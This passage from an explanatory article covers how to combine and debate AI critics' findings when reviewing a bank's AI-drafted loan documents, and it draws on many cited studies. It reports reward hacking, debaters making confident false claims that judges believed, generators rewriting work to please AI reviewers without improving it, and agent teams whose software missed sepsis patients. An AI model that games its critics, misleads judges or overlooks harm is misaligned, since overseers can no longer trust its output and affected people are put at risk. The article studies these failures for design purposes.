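3. An output critic compares the finished result with the criteria in the plan.
4. If the critics keep rejecting the work, the system returns to the user for a new plan.

Over 522 sessions with customers, users accepted the result in 92.1%.

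| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 130 |
| Recovered after the code critic intervened | 337 |
| Recovered after the chart critic intervened | 7 |
| Recovered after the output critic intervened | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 |

These figures measure how often users were satisfied, not how often the results were correct, and a user can accept a wrong total. The study also can't show how many false alarms the vetoes add, because Vijayaraghavan and colleagues treated all 392 sessions that did not pass at the first attempt as faulty, which gave the system an initial error rate of 75%. If a critic rejected a sound draft and then accepted a slightly different one, the session would count as a successful recovery.

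In the sessions that needed retries, the retries used 38.6% of the computing credits, adding 63% to the credits used by the first attempts. That figure doesn't include the critics' review of those first attempts. Of the 392 sessions, the 28% with six or more retries used 68% of the retry credits.

Long runs of retries also weaken the veto. Suppose a critic has a 90% chance of noticing a certain fault each time it reads a draft, and the writers never fix it. Over seven readings, there is a 52% chance that the critic will miss the fault at least once, and a single miss is enough to get the draft past its veto. A limit on retries, after which a person reviews the draft, prevents such long runs.

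The company compared its system with a single model on one task, matching nine invoices to an expense report. The system was right in 18 of 20 trials and the single model in 6 of 10. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in the system's favour would occur by chance about one time in 13. The single model got only one attempt per trial, so the system's retries could explain part of the gap.

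### When two correct findings conflict

The Isotopes system sends a case to a person when critics reject it for contradictory reasons, but this never happened in the 522 sessions. Its code and chart critics examine different things, but a fairness critic and a compliance critic can require opposite changes to the same document.

For example, suppose an AI drafts two versions of the bank's personal loan application form. One asks for the applicant's ethnicity, so the fairness critic can compare outcomes by group and correct decisions before they go out. The compliance critic objects under Regulation B, whose exception for self-testing doesn't cover answers the bank would also use to change decisions. The other leaves the question out, and the fairness critic objects that it can't compare the groups.

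| Form | Risk critic | Compliance critic | Fairness critic | Majority | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for ethnicity | No finding | Objects | No finding | Approved | Blocked |
| Does not ask | No finding | No finding | Objects | Approved | Blocked |

A majority vote approves both forms, and a veto blocks both. Adding a second fairness critic makes the vote three to one for asking and two to two for not asking, but that difference depends only on how many critics of each type the bank chose to run. MDForge's formula gives both forms 0.67 if the critics have equal weights. Unequal weights would break the tie, but they are based on past accuracy, which has no bearing on whether the law or the comparison should come first.

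The bank needs a *priority order*, which is a rule, decided in advance, about which kind of finding prevails. It could decide that a clear legal prohibition overrides any other finding, and that among lawful options the critics should prefer the one that allows the best fairness check. This would rule out the form that asks for ethnicity. It would also give the bank a reason to look for a better option than not asking, such as estimating ethnicity from names and addresses, or collecting it for a separate test that doesn't influence decisions.

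Without a written order of priority for the critics' findings, the judge has to choose which finding prevails, and a model acting as judge may choose differently in two similar cases. The choice also involves values, so the people who answer for the bank's conduct should make it.

Under a strict order of priority, the slightest legal doubt would outweigh the most serious unfairness. The bank can limit this problem by letting a compliance finding prevail only if it cites a rule that clearly applies, and by sending doubtful cases to a person. For example, a lawyer would decide whether the self-testing exception covers a particular use of the data. Escalation works best for cases that the order doesn't settle, because if the bank escalated every finding, its staff would have to read all the false alarms too.

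### Consistent critics and an inconsistent verdict

A panel's combined findings can also be inconsistent even when each member's findings are consistent. Suppose the bank will send a refusal only if the loan is too risky and the letter is lawful, and it asks three general critics to judge both conditions.

| | Is the loan too risky? | Is the letter lawful? | Should the bank send the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
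| Critic A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critic B | Yes | No | No |
| Critic C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority finds that both conditions hold but also that the bank should not send the letter, and this combination breaks the bank's own rule. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, where the result can depend on whether the court counts votes on each issue or on the final verdict.

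List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that changing the voting threshold does not solve it. They considered rules that meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any combination of individually consistent opinions.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter which member holds which opinion.
- *Systematicity*: the rule treats every proposition alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same result.

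No such rule can guarantee a set of collective judgements that is complete, consistent and includes everything that follows from it. The table shows why for three critics. Two critics accept "the loan is too risky", two accept "the letter is lawful", and two accept "these are not both true". A rule that meets the conditions must accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Accepting none also leads to a contradiction, because the panel must then accept that the loan isn't too risky, that the letter isn't lawful, and that "the loan is too risky" and "the letter is lawful" are both true.

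Each practical solution gives up one of these requirements. The bank can count votes only on the separate conditions and derive the decision from them, which here means sending the letter although two of the three critics would have stopped it. It can also give one person the authority to settle such cases, or require a larger majority. With $k$ linked propositions, a majority of more than $(k-1)/k$ prevents contradictions. Here $k$ is 3, so all three critics would have to agree, and the panel would reach no verdict on any of the questions in the table.

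Counting votes on each condition separately shows which ones the panel got wrong. But List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about which judgements are the premises and which is the conclusion. For example, a critic confident that a refusal is wrong might reasonably infer that one of the reasons for it is mistaken.

Dietrich and List (2007) show in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* that the problem can arise even when each critic answers only its own question. In the bank's case, the risk critic would decide whether the expected loss is over the limit, and the compliance critic would decide whether being over the limit requires the bank to refuse.

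| | Is the loss over the limit? | If it is, must the bank refuse? | Must the bank refuse this loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk critic | Yes | No | No |
| Compliance critic | No | Yes | No |
| Panel, with each critic deciding its own question | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The panel concludes that the bank must refuse, although both critics would have concluded the opposite. Dietrich and List prove that, when propositions are linked in this way, no consistent rule can both let two members decide their own questions and always respect unanimous opinions. The result also holds if the members can only veto on their own questions, as long as the panel must reach a verdict on every proposition.

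In this example the bank should probably follow each critic's answer to the question in its own specialty. Each critic's opinion on whether to refuse depends on a view about the other's subject, where it has less evidence. If each critic first accepted the other's answer, both would conclude that the bank must refuse.

### Combined verdicts as a training signal

Developers also use critics' scores to train the generator. A formula combines each draft's scores into a single reward, and training makes high-reward drafts more likely. If the formula is a weighted sum, a good score from one critic can make up for a failing score from another. For example, if all critics score from 0 to 1, and risk and compliance each have a weight of 0.4 and fairness has 0.2, a draft that scores 0 on fairness can still earn a reward of 0.8 out of 1.

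| Draft | Risk | Compliance | Fairness | Weighted sum | Zero if any score is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A generator trained on the weighted sum learns to write drafts like A, which fails completely on fairness. Raising the weight on fairness would change this result, but any fixed set of weights still lets high scores on other criteria make up for some loss of fairness. A constraint prevents this, because draft A loses the reward however well it scores on the other criteria.

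Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, used constraints of this kind at Meta. Their "mixture of judges" had five automatic critics, which checked for needless refusals, failure to follow precise instructions, wrong answers in mathematics and code, factual errors and unsafe content. The type of request determined which critics applied. A response that failed any of its checks counted as a violation, and a separate model scored responses for quality. Training favoured high-scoring responses without violations.

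Xu and colleagues argued that fixed weights of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness might suit ordinary requests but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Their method beat PPO, a standard training algorithm, by 12.5% on a test of difficult questions and 5% on a coding test. Under PPO, coding scores eventually dropped sharply, which they attributed to reward hacking. Their method also trained separately on each type of task and used new algorithms, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the constraints.

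Weighted sums remain the default way of combining scores on written criteria, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), but several recent methods restrict them. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, penalises a dimension of behaviour when the agent breaks a strict criterion in it. It then takes a weighted sum of the dimensions, so a good score on another dimension can still offset the penalty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if all of them are met. This stops a generator from earning credit for the easy criteria in a group while missing the one that matters, but a good score on one group can still make up for failing another.

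Other methods let one failure cancel the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by zero if a response breaks any of the constraints it adds against reward hacking. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, does the same when an agent fails a mandatory requirement:

$$r = G \, \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the agent meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, and $G$ is 1 only if the agent meets every mandatory requirement. The weights still distinguish between acceptable answers, but a high weighted score can't make up for failing a mandatory requirement.

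*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is stricter about partial success. It cancels the reward if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If all three briefs were essential, draft B would get nothing either, so the reward would not favour it over A. The main drawback of constraints in training is that when every draft fails, the reward doesn't show which came closest. In one of their algorithms, Xu and colleagues skip a request when none of the responses passes.

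A constraint also needs a reliable way to check whether it has been met. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics using the average score from four models, including the one being trained. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average score kept rising. Comparing each result with the known answer would have exposed the problem, but the method is meant for tasks with no known answer. Judging fairness is often such a task, so enforcing a fairness constraint with an unreliable critic can reward drafts that the critic wrongly rates as fair.

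## Reconciling critics through debate

Votes, vetoes and weights all use the critics' findings without checking them. Suppose the compliance critic reports that a refusal letter gives no reasons, but the rule only requires the letter to tell the applicant how to request them, and it does. A veto would block the letter, and a majority vote would drop true findings along with this false one. If another model can answer the critic before the judge decides, it can point to the relevant sentence in the letter, and the judge can reject the finding because it is false.

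Debate might therefore remove false findings without losing true ones, as the third premise requires. But it might also remove true findings, because a persuasive reply can convince a judge to reject them.

### A critic, a defender and a judge

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed a debate to decide whether a chatbot's response to a jailbreak is harmful. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a chatbot's safeguards, for example by hiding a harmful aim inside a story.

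1. Software passes very short responses, and short ones containing words such as "sorry" or "cannot", as safe refusals. A model screens the others for refusals.
2. The system strips out noise and picks the five aspects of safety most relevant to the case, so that both sides argue about the same things.
3. The critic points out safety violations and proposes a risk level. The defender replies with context, other readings or counter-evidence, and proposes its own level.
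4. They continue for up to three rounds. The debate stops early if both propose the same level or if a new turn mostly repeats an old one.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives a score from 1, for completely safe, to 10, for direct and detailed help with something harmful. The system converts the score into a yes-or-no verdict.

Suppose a user asks for a story about a swindler who emails a bank's customers, and the response includes the email. The critic argues that anyone could copy it. The defender replies that it names no real bank and contains no link. In the next round, the critic answers that adding both would take a minute. A single judge might have thought of all three points, but the debate makes it more likely that someone raises them.

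Lin and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on 11,100 responses using *kappa*, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The debate scored 0.733 with a small model, Qwen3-14B, in every role. GPT-4o judging alone scored 0.759 but cost more than twice as much per response. Without debate, the small model scored 0.571. One round of debate raised this to 0.696, about three quarters of the eventual gain, while a fourth and fifth round lowered the score slightly.

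These results show that debate can bring a small model close to an older large one, but not that debate was the best use of the money. For the price of three rounds, the small model could have judged each response three times without debate, and Lin and colleagues did not test a vote of those three verdicts. The task also has only one brief, so the defender never has to weigh one kind of fault against another.

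### Jurors with personas

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) combines debate with a vote to decide which of two answers to a question is better. In the cheaper of the system's two versions, three advocates for each answer write defences in parallel, and a judge scores the two sides. Five jurors then read the anonymised transcript and vote. Each juror has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor, a social worker or a technology entrepreneur.

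On a set of conversational questions, this version agreed with human preferences 85.1% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a single judge, and used about 3.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write). The other version, in which one advocate per answer argues over several rounds, reached 86.3% but used about 50% more tokens than the first.

| Jurors | Without personas | With personas |
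|---|---|---|
| One | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Five | 81.3% | 85.1% |

Most of the improvement came from having more jurors. A lone juror without a persona did exactly as well as the single judge, who reads no debate. Either that juror read the advocates' arguments and the arguments didn't make it more accurate, or it didn't read them and none of these figures isolates the effect of debate. *Debate or Vote* (2025) argues more generally that voting explains most of the gain researchers had credited to debate.

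Giving jurors personas mattered more than which personas they had. Random sets of five, drawn from a pool of 50, averaged 85.9%, while the hand-picked set scored 86.1% and jurors without personas 82.7%. Personas also helped much more on subjective tasks such as writing and role play (5.7 points) than on mathematics, coding and factual questions (0.5 points). But all five jurors answer the same question, so they form a redundant panel with varied outlooks. None has a separate brief, such as checking a letter against a regulation.

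### Debate compared with the alternatives

If voting explained all of debate's benefit, debate would not help a judge deciding alone. Three later studies test this more directly, and their results depend heavily on the task and on how the models debate.

In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave data-cleaning tasks to a generator and a critic. The critic challenged each part of the generator's work and the generator revised it, with no separate judge. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had two different models debate whether an AI answer contained an error, under three sets of instructions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked a weaker model to judge whether a stronger model had solved a programming problem or a logic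 puzzle.

The scores in the table all combine precision with detection rate. F1 weights them equally, F2 gives more weight to detection, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

| Study and task | Comparison | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parmar and colleagues: finding errors in tables | One agent | F1 0.191 | 0.465 |
| Same task | Majority of five samples | F1 0.176 | 0.465 |
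| Chen and colleagues: debaters told to win | Better model alone | F2 81.0 | 62.1 |
| Debaters told to agree | Better model alone | F2 81.0 | 82.1 |
| Debaters told to inform the judge | Better model alone | F2 81.0 | 83.5 |
| Elasky and colleagues: programming, three pairs of models | Solver defends its answer, no critic | Macro-F1 | +14.0, +1.4 and −0.2 points |
| Logic puzzles, two pairs | Solver defends its answer, no critic | Macro-F1 | +14.0 and +15.7 points |

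### When an objection does more good than harm

Parmar and colleagues derive a condition that explains some of this variation. Let $p_g$ be the share of items the generator gets right at first, $p_c$ the chance that the critic judges an item correctly, and $p_r$ the chance that the generator's replacement is right after the critic correctly rejects an item.

Debate rescues an item if the item was wrong, the critic rejected it and the repair worked, which has probability $(1-p_g)\,p_c\,p_r$. Debate spoils an item if the item was right and the critic rejected it anyway, which has probability $p_g(1-p_c)$. So debate helps when

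$$(1-p_g)\,p_c\,p_r > p_g(1-p_c)$$

Dividing both sides by $(1-p_g)(1-p_c)$ gives

$$\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\,p_r > \frac{p_g}{1-p_g}$$

The left side is the critic's odds of being right, reduced by the chance that a repair fails. The right side is the odds that the generator's original output was right.

Suppose a bank's AI drafts 100 refusal letters and 70 are sound. The critic judges 80% of letters correctly, and 90% of repairs work. Debate fixes about 22 of the 30 faulty letters and spoils 14 sound ones, a net gain of about eight. If 90 letters had been sound, it would have fixed about seven and spoiled 18. With this critic, debate stops helping once more than about 78% of first drafts are sound. As generators improve, their critics have to improve too, or debate will spoil more drafts than it fixes.

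How often repairs work matters just as much. If 70 letters are sound but only 20% of repairs work, debate fixes about five flawed letters and still spoils 14 sound ones. Adding a missing notice is easy, but rewriting a vague account of a company's prospects may introduce new errors.

The formula uses one number for two different skills. A critic can be good at catching faults but poor at leaving sound work alone, or the reverse. With a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the condition becomes

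$$(1-p_g)\,d\,p_r > p_g f$$

A critic that catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags only 5% of sound letters would help even when 90 of the 100 are sound, because it would rescue about seven letters and spoil between four and five. If a defender can reply to the critic and expose false objections before anyone acts on them, $f$ falls, and the debate is worthwhile as long as $d$ doesn't fall too far with it.

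Parmar and colleagues report that the condition predicts the direction of debate's effect on all nine types of task they tested, and that it gives no false positives in 19 comparisons from other papers. This support is weaker than it sounds because they rate the critic's accuracy only as "high" or "low", so they had no figure to put into the formula. Where they do give a figure for error detection, it is the precision of the debate's final output, which is part of the result they are trying to predict. The condition is more useful as a list of things to measure than as an established law.

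### Finding errors and writing plans

Finding errors in tables met all three requirements. The single agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, did badly, the critic could look up each supposed error in the table, and often the only repair needed was to withdraw a false finding. Debate raised precision from 28% to 69% and the detection rate from 17% to 44%. Removing false findings cannot raise the detection rate, so the debate must also have led the generator to errors it had missed.

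Repeated sampling did not help, but its five samples used less than half as many tokens as the debate. They also went to a majority vote, which discards any error that only one or two samples find. Parmar and colleagues did not test pooling all the errors the samples found, which would have given repeated sampling a better chance of matching the debate's detection rate.

An improvement from debate can also come mostly from fixing the output's format. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, debate raised F1 from 0.078 to 0.388, but the single agent's output had been unreadable for 87 of the 100 tables because of its format. Stricter formatting instructions raised the single agent's score to 0.374 without debate. The gains for two other models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, were real but small, at about 0.07 each.

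When the generator had to write a plan for cleaning a table, however, text-only debate lowered the share of steps that used columns present in the table. The share fell for all four models, although no single drop was statistically significant in the main experiment. In the transcripts, the critic, which had been told to challenge everything, raised 23.5 points per task, and the generator accepted 95% of what the critic said. The share fell because about half of the steps the generator added in response had no basis in the data.

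Parmar and colleagues then let the critic run code on the table and told the generator to act only on objections that cited specific evidence.

| Arrangement, with Claude 4 Sonnet | Steps that use real columns |
|---|---|
| One agent | 81.4% |
| One agent checking its own work with code | 80.1% |
| Debate in text only | 74.3% |
| Debate, critic runs code | 81.7% |
| Same, and the generator requires evidence | 86.7% |

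They conclude that a separate critic is essential, because the agent that checked its own work with the same tool did not improve. But a separate critic with the tool scored less than two points higher than that agent. A clear gain came only when the generator also stopped accepting unsupported objections. The measure is also narrow, because a plan can use real columns and still clean them wrongly.

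A bank should require every critic to quote the passage, figure or rule that its finding rests on, and let the generator disregard findings without such a quotation. This also helps when critics disagree, because the generator can check a quotation without the critic's specialist knowledge.

### What the debaters are trying to achieve

Chen and colleagues tested three sets of instructions, each giving the debaters a different aim. In competitive debate, each model tries to persuade the judge to accept its assigned verdict. In consensus-seeking debate, the two models revise their views until they agree. In collaborative debate, each supplies evidence the other has missed, concedes correct points and admits weaknesses in its own claims. Software checks that their quotations match the source word for word.

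Competitive debate was much worse than using the better model alone. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made false claims with great confidence, and judges believed them. Consensus-seeking debate failed less visibly. The models often repeated each other, and which side gave way had little to do with which side was right. Similarly, after the AI reviewers read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

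Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. A competitive debater gains by winning whether or not it is right, and it faces no direct penalty for any message it sends. There is therefore always an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from the messages, meaning that neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. Chen and colleagues prove that collaborative debate is at least as good as competitive debate. However, their definitions compare the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of the other two kinds, so the ranking partly reflects how they set up the comparison.

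The measured advantage of collaborative debate over a single model is small. Over ten runs with two models of similar ability, debate raised F2 by 2.6 points, or 2.1 when the models swapped roles. It also beat repeated sampling and voting with the same amount of compute, which suggests that voting doesn't explain all of the gain. But F2 gives little weight to false alarms. In a single run with the same two models, debate raised the average F2 by 4.1 points and F1 by only 1.4. On one of the three tasks, the scores imply that debate caught every faulty answer but that 36% of its flags were wrong.

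Lin and colleagues also set a critic against a defender, and their debate worked. One likely reason is that their debaters can concede. Each proposes its own risk level, and the debate ends when the levels match. The critic that Elasky and colleagues used can agree with the answer from the start. Chen's competitive debaters, however, must defend their assigned verdict, however weak, and they debate even when both models gave the same answer beforehand. Skipping the debate when the models already agreed improved competitive debate, but it still did worse than collaborative debate. A compliance critic should likewise be free to withdraw a finding after reading the reply, and no one should score it on how many of its findings remain.

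### Whether the judge checks the critic

A good objection doesn't help if the judge doesn't examine it. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped three of their five pairs of models. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's claims for itself.

A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, was the judge in one of the two pairs that debate did not help. Without a critic, it did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic in the transcript, that fell to 16–31%. It summarised the disagreement without testing either side's claims. The critic was also no better than the judge in this pair, so the experiment can't show which problem mattered more. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat both conditions as a hypothesis.

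Where debate worked, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own. A bank that trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly and saved the cost of a judge. A judge makes sense when the critic is more capable than the judge but nobody can be sure it is honest, the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind in 2018.

In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the solver's answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate. Together with the large gain from the first round in Lin's experiment, this suggests that a bank should begin with one objection and one decision, and add more rounds only if a test shows that they help.

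A judge might try to save effort by examining only the objections the critic seems unsure of. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea. One model argues for an essay's score and another attacks the argument. The researchers measure each model's confidence by the probability it gives to the words it writes, and a separate model rates the quality of the reasoning.

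The average correlation between confidence and quality was 0.34 for the model making the case and 0.18 for the one attacking it. The first model was less confident in a seriously flawed argument than in a sound one 80% of the time. This was true only 63% of the time for the critic, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are optimistic because each correlation is the strongest from many ways of measuring confidence. The results suggest that confidence is a poor substitute for evidence, particularly in critics, but the study covers one task and doesn't report whether debate made the scores more accurate.

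### Debate as a training signal

When developers use a judge's verdicts as training rewards, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it. In the three pairs that debate helped, it lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. However, Elasky and colleagues measured only the quality of the verdicts and did not train a model on them.

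In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) used two methods to train models to write Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions. In one, an agent lists a greeting's strengths, another lists its weaknesses, a judge weighs them and a fourth agent reviews the judge's reasoning. The resulting preferences are used to train a reward model, which then scores greetings during training. In the other, a single AI judge working from written principles gives the rewards directly.

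The debating agents were slightly better at telling popular greetings from unpopular ones, at 87.6% against 85.5%. Part of that lead may come from the popular greetings they could look up as examples. The models trained by the two methods were almost equally good. For less common occasions, human experts rated 91.2% of greetings excellent with the debate-based reward and 92.4% with the single judge. The debate-based method also needed an extra stage of training on examples, because training with its reward model alone did not reach a stable result. More accurate labels therefore did not lead to better greetings, but this may not hold for loan decisions, and the two methods differ in more than the debate.

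### Reports that professionals preferred

*Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a task much closer to the bank's. The system writes about a company's ability to repay a loan, using information such as management stability, competition and government support. Two teams of three agents debate in ten steps. Each side presents a case based on at least three signals, answers the other side's case, cross-examines it and closes without introducing new evidence. Another agent turns the debate into a report that presents both sides without declaring a winner.

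Five credit professionals rated reports on three South Korean companies without knowing which system had written them. They rated the debate-based reports significantly higher than a single agent's for adequacy of explanation, practical usefulness and ease of use. They also rated trustworthiness, but the summary of results does not list it among the significant improvements. The debate took about 92 seconds per company and the single agent about 12, while professionals estimated that the same work would take about half an hour by hand.

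The trial measured how good the reports seemed to the raters but did not count the faults each report caught. Nobody inserted errors into the company data or checked whether the borrowers later repaid. The debate-based reports had more developed arguments, which can make a report more convincing whether or not its conclusions are right. There were only five raters, and even if none had a real preference, all five would lean the same way one time in 16. The trial gives a bank some reason to think its staff would find such reports useful, but no evidence that the staff would make better loans by using them.

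### Which disputes a debate can settle

Critics can disagree about whether a finding is true or about which of two true findings should take priority. Debate can help settle disputes about truth when the evidence is available. If a defender challenges the compliance critic's claim that a notice is missing, the judge can read the letter. If the risk critic doubts that the postcode decided the case, someone can resubmit the application with a different postcode. In the data-cleaning experiments, debate worked best where the critic could look up the answer.

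More evidence doesn't settle the second kind of conflict. If the risk critic recommends keeping the postcode in the score and the fairness critic recommends removing it, a debate might still reveal a fact that resolves the conflict, such as another measure that predicts default equally well without being a proxy for ethnicity. If there is no such fact, Parmar's condition doesn't apply, because it assumes that one answer is correct. Without a priority order from the bank, the outcome may then depend on which critic's argument is more persuasive.

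Adding viewpoints doesn't settle which concern should take priority. In Oxford's ADEPT ethics panels, changing two of the personas changed the arguments but not the decision. That stability doesn't show that the panel gave each concern the right weight. D3's personas helped most on subjective questions, but success there meant predicting which answer people would prefer. It didn't establish whether a bank should follow those preferences.

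Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes a way of keeping the two kinds of dispute apart. D3's jurors have different outlooks but do the same job. Wahi instead divides a single judge's work among four roles, using the example of rating program code from 1 to 5:

- The *examiner* lists the facts, such as whether the program releases the memory it uses, and may not comment on quality.
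- The *advocate* argues for the highest score that those facts support.
- The *challenger* argues that the code has serious defects.
- The *adjudicator* checks the challenger's claims against the list of facts and explains its reasoning before giving scores.

If the adjudicator confirms certain defects, the score cannot exceed a fixed cap. A serious memory leak, for example, limits the robustness score to 2, however well the advocate argues. The roles debate only whether the defect exists, because the cap is set in advance.

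A bank could use the same arrangement for its refusal letters. An examiner would record which factors lowered the applicant's score and which notices the letter contains, and the critics and a defender would argue from that record. Under the bank's priority order, a confirmed breach of the law would stop the letter. An unresolved conflict between risk and fairness would go to a person. Wahi has not tested the four-role design and makes no claims about its performance. The design would take four model calls instead of the one needed for a single judge, and Wahi warns that the debate might produce a well-reasoned transcript but the same lenient verdict.

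## Failures that come from having several critics

The last premise in the case for a divided panel is that any failures added by having several critics do not outweigh the gain. Some failures, such as a generator ignoring a correct finding or tailoring its output to what critics rate highly, also happen with a single critic, so they count against a panel only if extra critics make them worse. Other failures happen only in a group, such as a fault that each critic leaves to another, or a bias that grows as models discuss a case.

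### Correct findings that the generator ignores

A critic's correct finding improves a letter only if the generator changes the letter in response. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 4,181 competition mathematics problems and compared two ways of delivering criticism. One open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, filled every role.

- In a pipeline, a planner breaks the problem into steps, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back with advice.
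- In a shared discussion, three peers work on one current answer, which any of them can reject or revise. They submit it only when all three approve.

| | Pipeline | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that point to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changes the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repairs that follow from a reviewer's guidance | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept after a false warning | 92% | 71% |
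| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, but the executor usually kept its own answer even when the criticism was right. A single agent that could retry after a failure solved 78.8% of the problems. Both arrangements did better, and nearly all of the gain came on the harder problems. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how criticism reaches the solver, because a peer in the discussion can rewrite the answer, while the pipeline's reviewer can only advise. In a smaller test with a different model, the gap in how often criticism was accepted was even wider (9.2% against 74.2%), but the arrangements ranked differently overall, so ignoring criticism more often doesn't always mean worse results.

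The generator can ignore criticism even when there is only one reviewer, as in the pipeline. A panel can make this worse by giving the generator more criticisms to address.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Requiring the executor to acknowledge each criticism lowered uptake to 17.5% and the share of problems solved to 82.5%. The executor could comply by acknowledging the advice without changing its answer. Putting the advice directly into the executor's working context raised the share solved to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline. But uptake was 22.7%, lower than in the original, so better uptake can't explain the improvement.

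Higher uptake is also harmful when most findings are false. The earlier critic reviewed 1,000 loan recommendations and raised 16 true findings and 98 false ones. Suppose any change to a faulty recommendation fixes it and any change to a sound one spoils it. The generator would fix 15 recommendations and spoil 28 at the discussion's rates, compared with about five fixed and eight spoiled at the pipeline's rates. A bank should therefore filter out false findings before it pushes the generator to act on the rest, and then have the critic that raised each remaining finding read the corrected letter.

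### Outputs written to please the critics

A generator can also satisfy critics without fixing anything. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had models rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR, with no new experiments and no person checking the changes. AI reviewers scored the papers before and after, and the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models. Most of the edits were stylistic, and the more substantial ones were mostly interpretations that the results didn't support. The researchers inferred from an analysis of the edits that the papers were no better, so clearer writing may account for part of the rise.

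Using a critic from a different company than the generator's may help, but it gives only limited protection. All three reviewing models raised more scores than they lowered. The two GPT reviewers tended to raise them more than the Claude reviewer did. GPT models had done the rewriting, so this fits other evidence that models favour their own style.

Baumann and colleagues tested reviewers that give an overall score. A compliance critic that has to quote the required notice from a letter should be harder to influence with style, because the notice is either present or missing. A fairness critic that reads only the generator's explanation is more exposed, because the generator can easily write a confident sentence about equal treatment. Baumann and colleagues recommend that conferences try to manipulate an AI reviewer before using it. A bank could do the same by rewording faulty letters without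 fixing the faults and checking whether its critics still report them.

### Faults that each agent leaves to another

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

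No software could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost $1,445 per patient on average. The share of sepsis cases that the agents' software caught therefore showed which goal they had given up.

Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders. With all five models tested, the team caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for two others, and one and five for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at three points, while the other models dropped between 12 and 17. So a bank can't tell from one task how a team will behave on another.

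Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished software on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned part even when they saw harm they would have dealt with if working alone.

The table shows how much each change improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column gives the share of the improvement that disappears after a statistical adjustment for testing, noticing and fixing.

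| Change | Improvement in cases caught | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 points | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% |

The specification seems to have worked differently from the safety lead. It made agents more cautious within their own parts of the job but didn't make them test the whole system more often. The adjustment is only correlational, and on the news task the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

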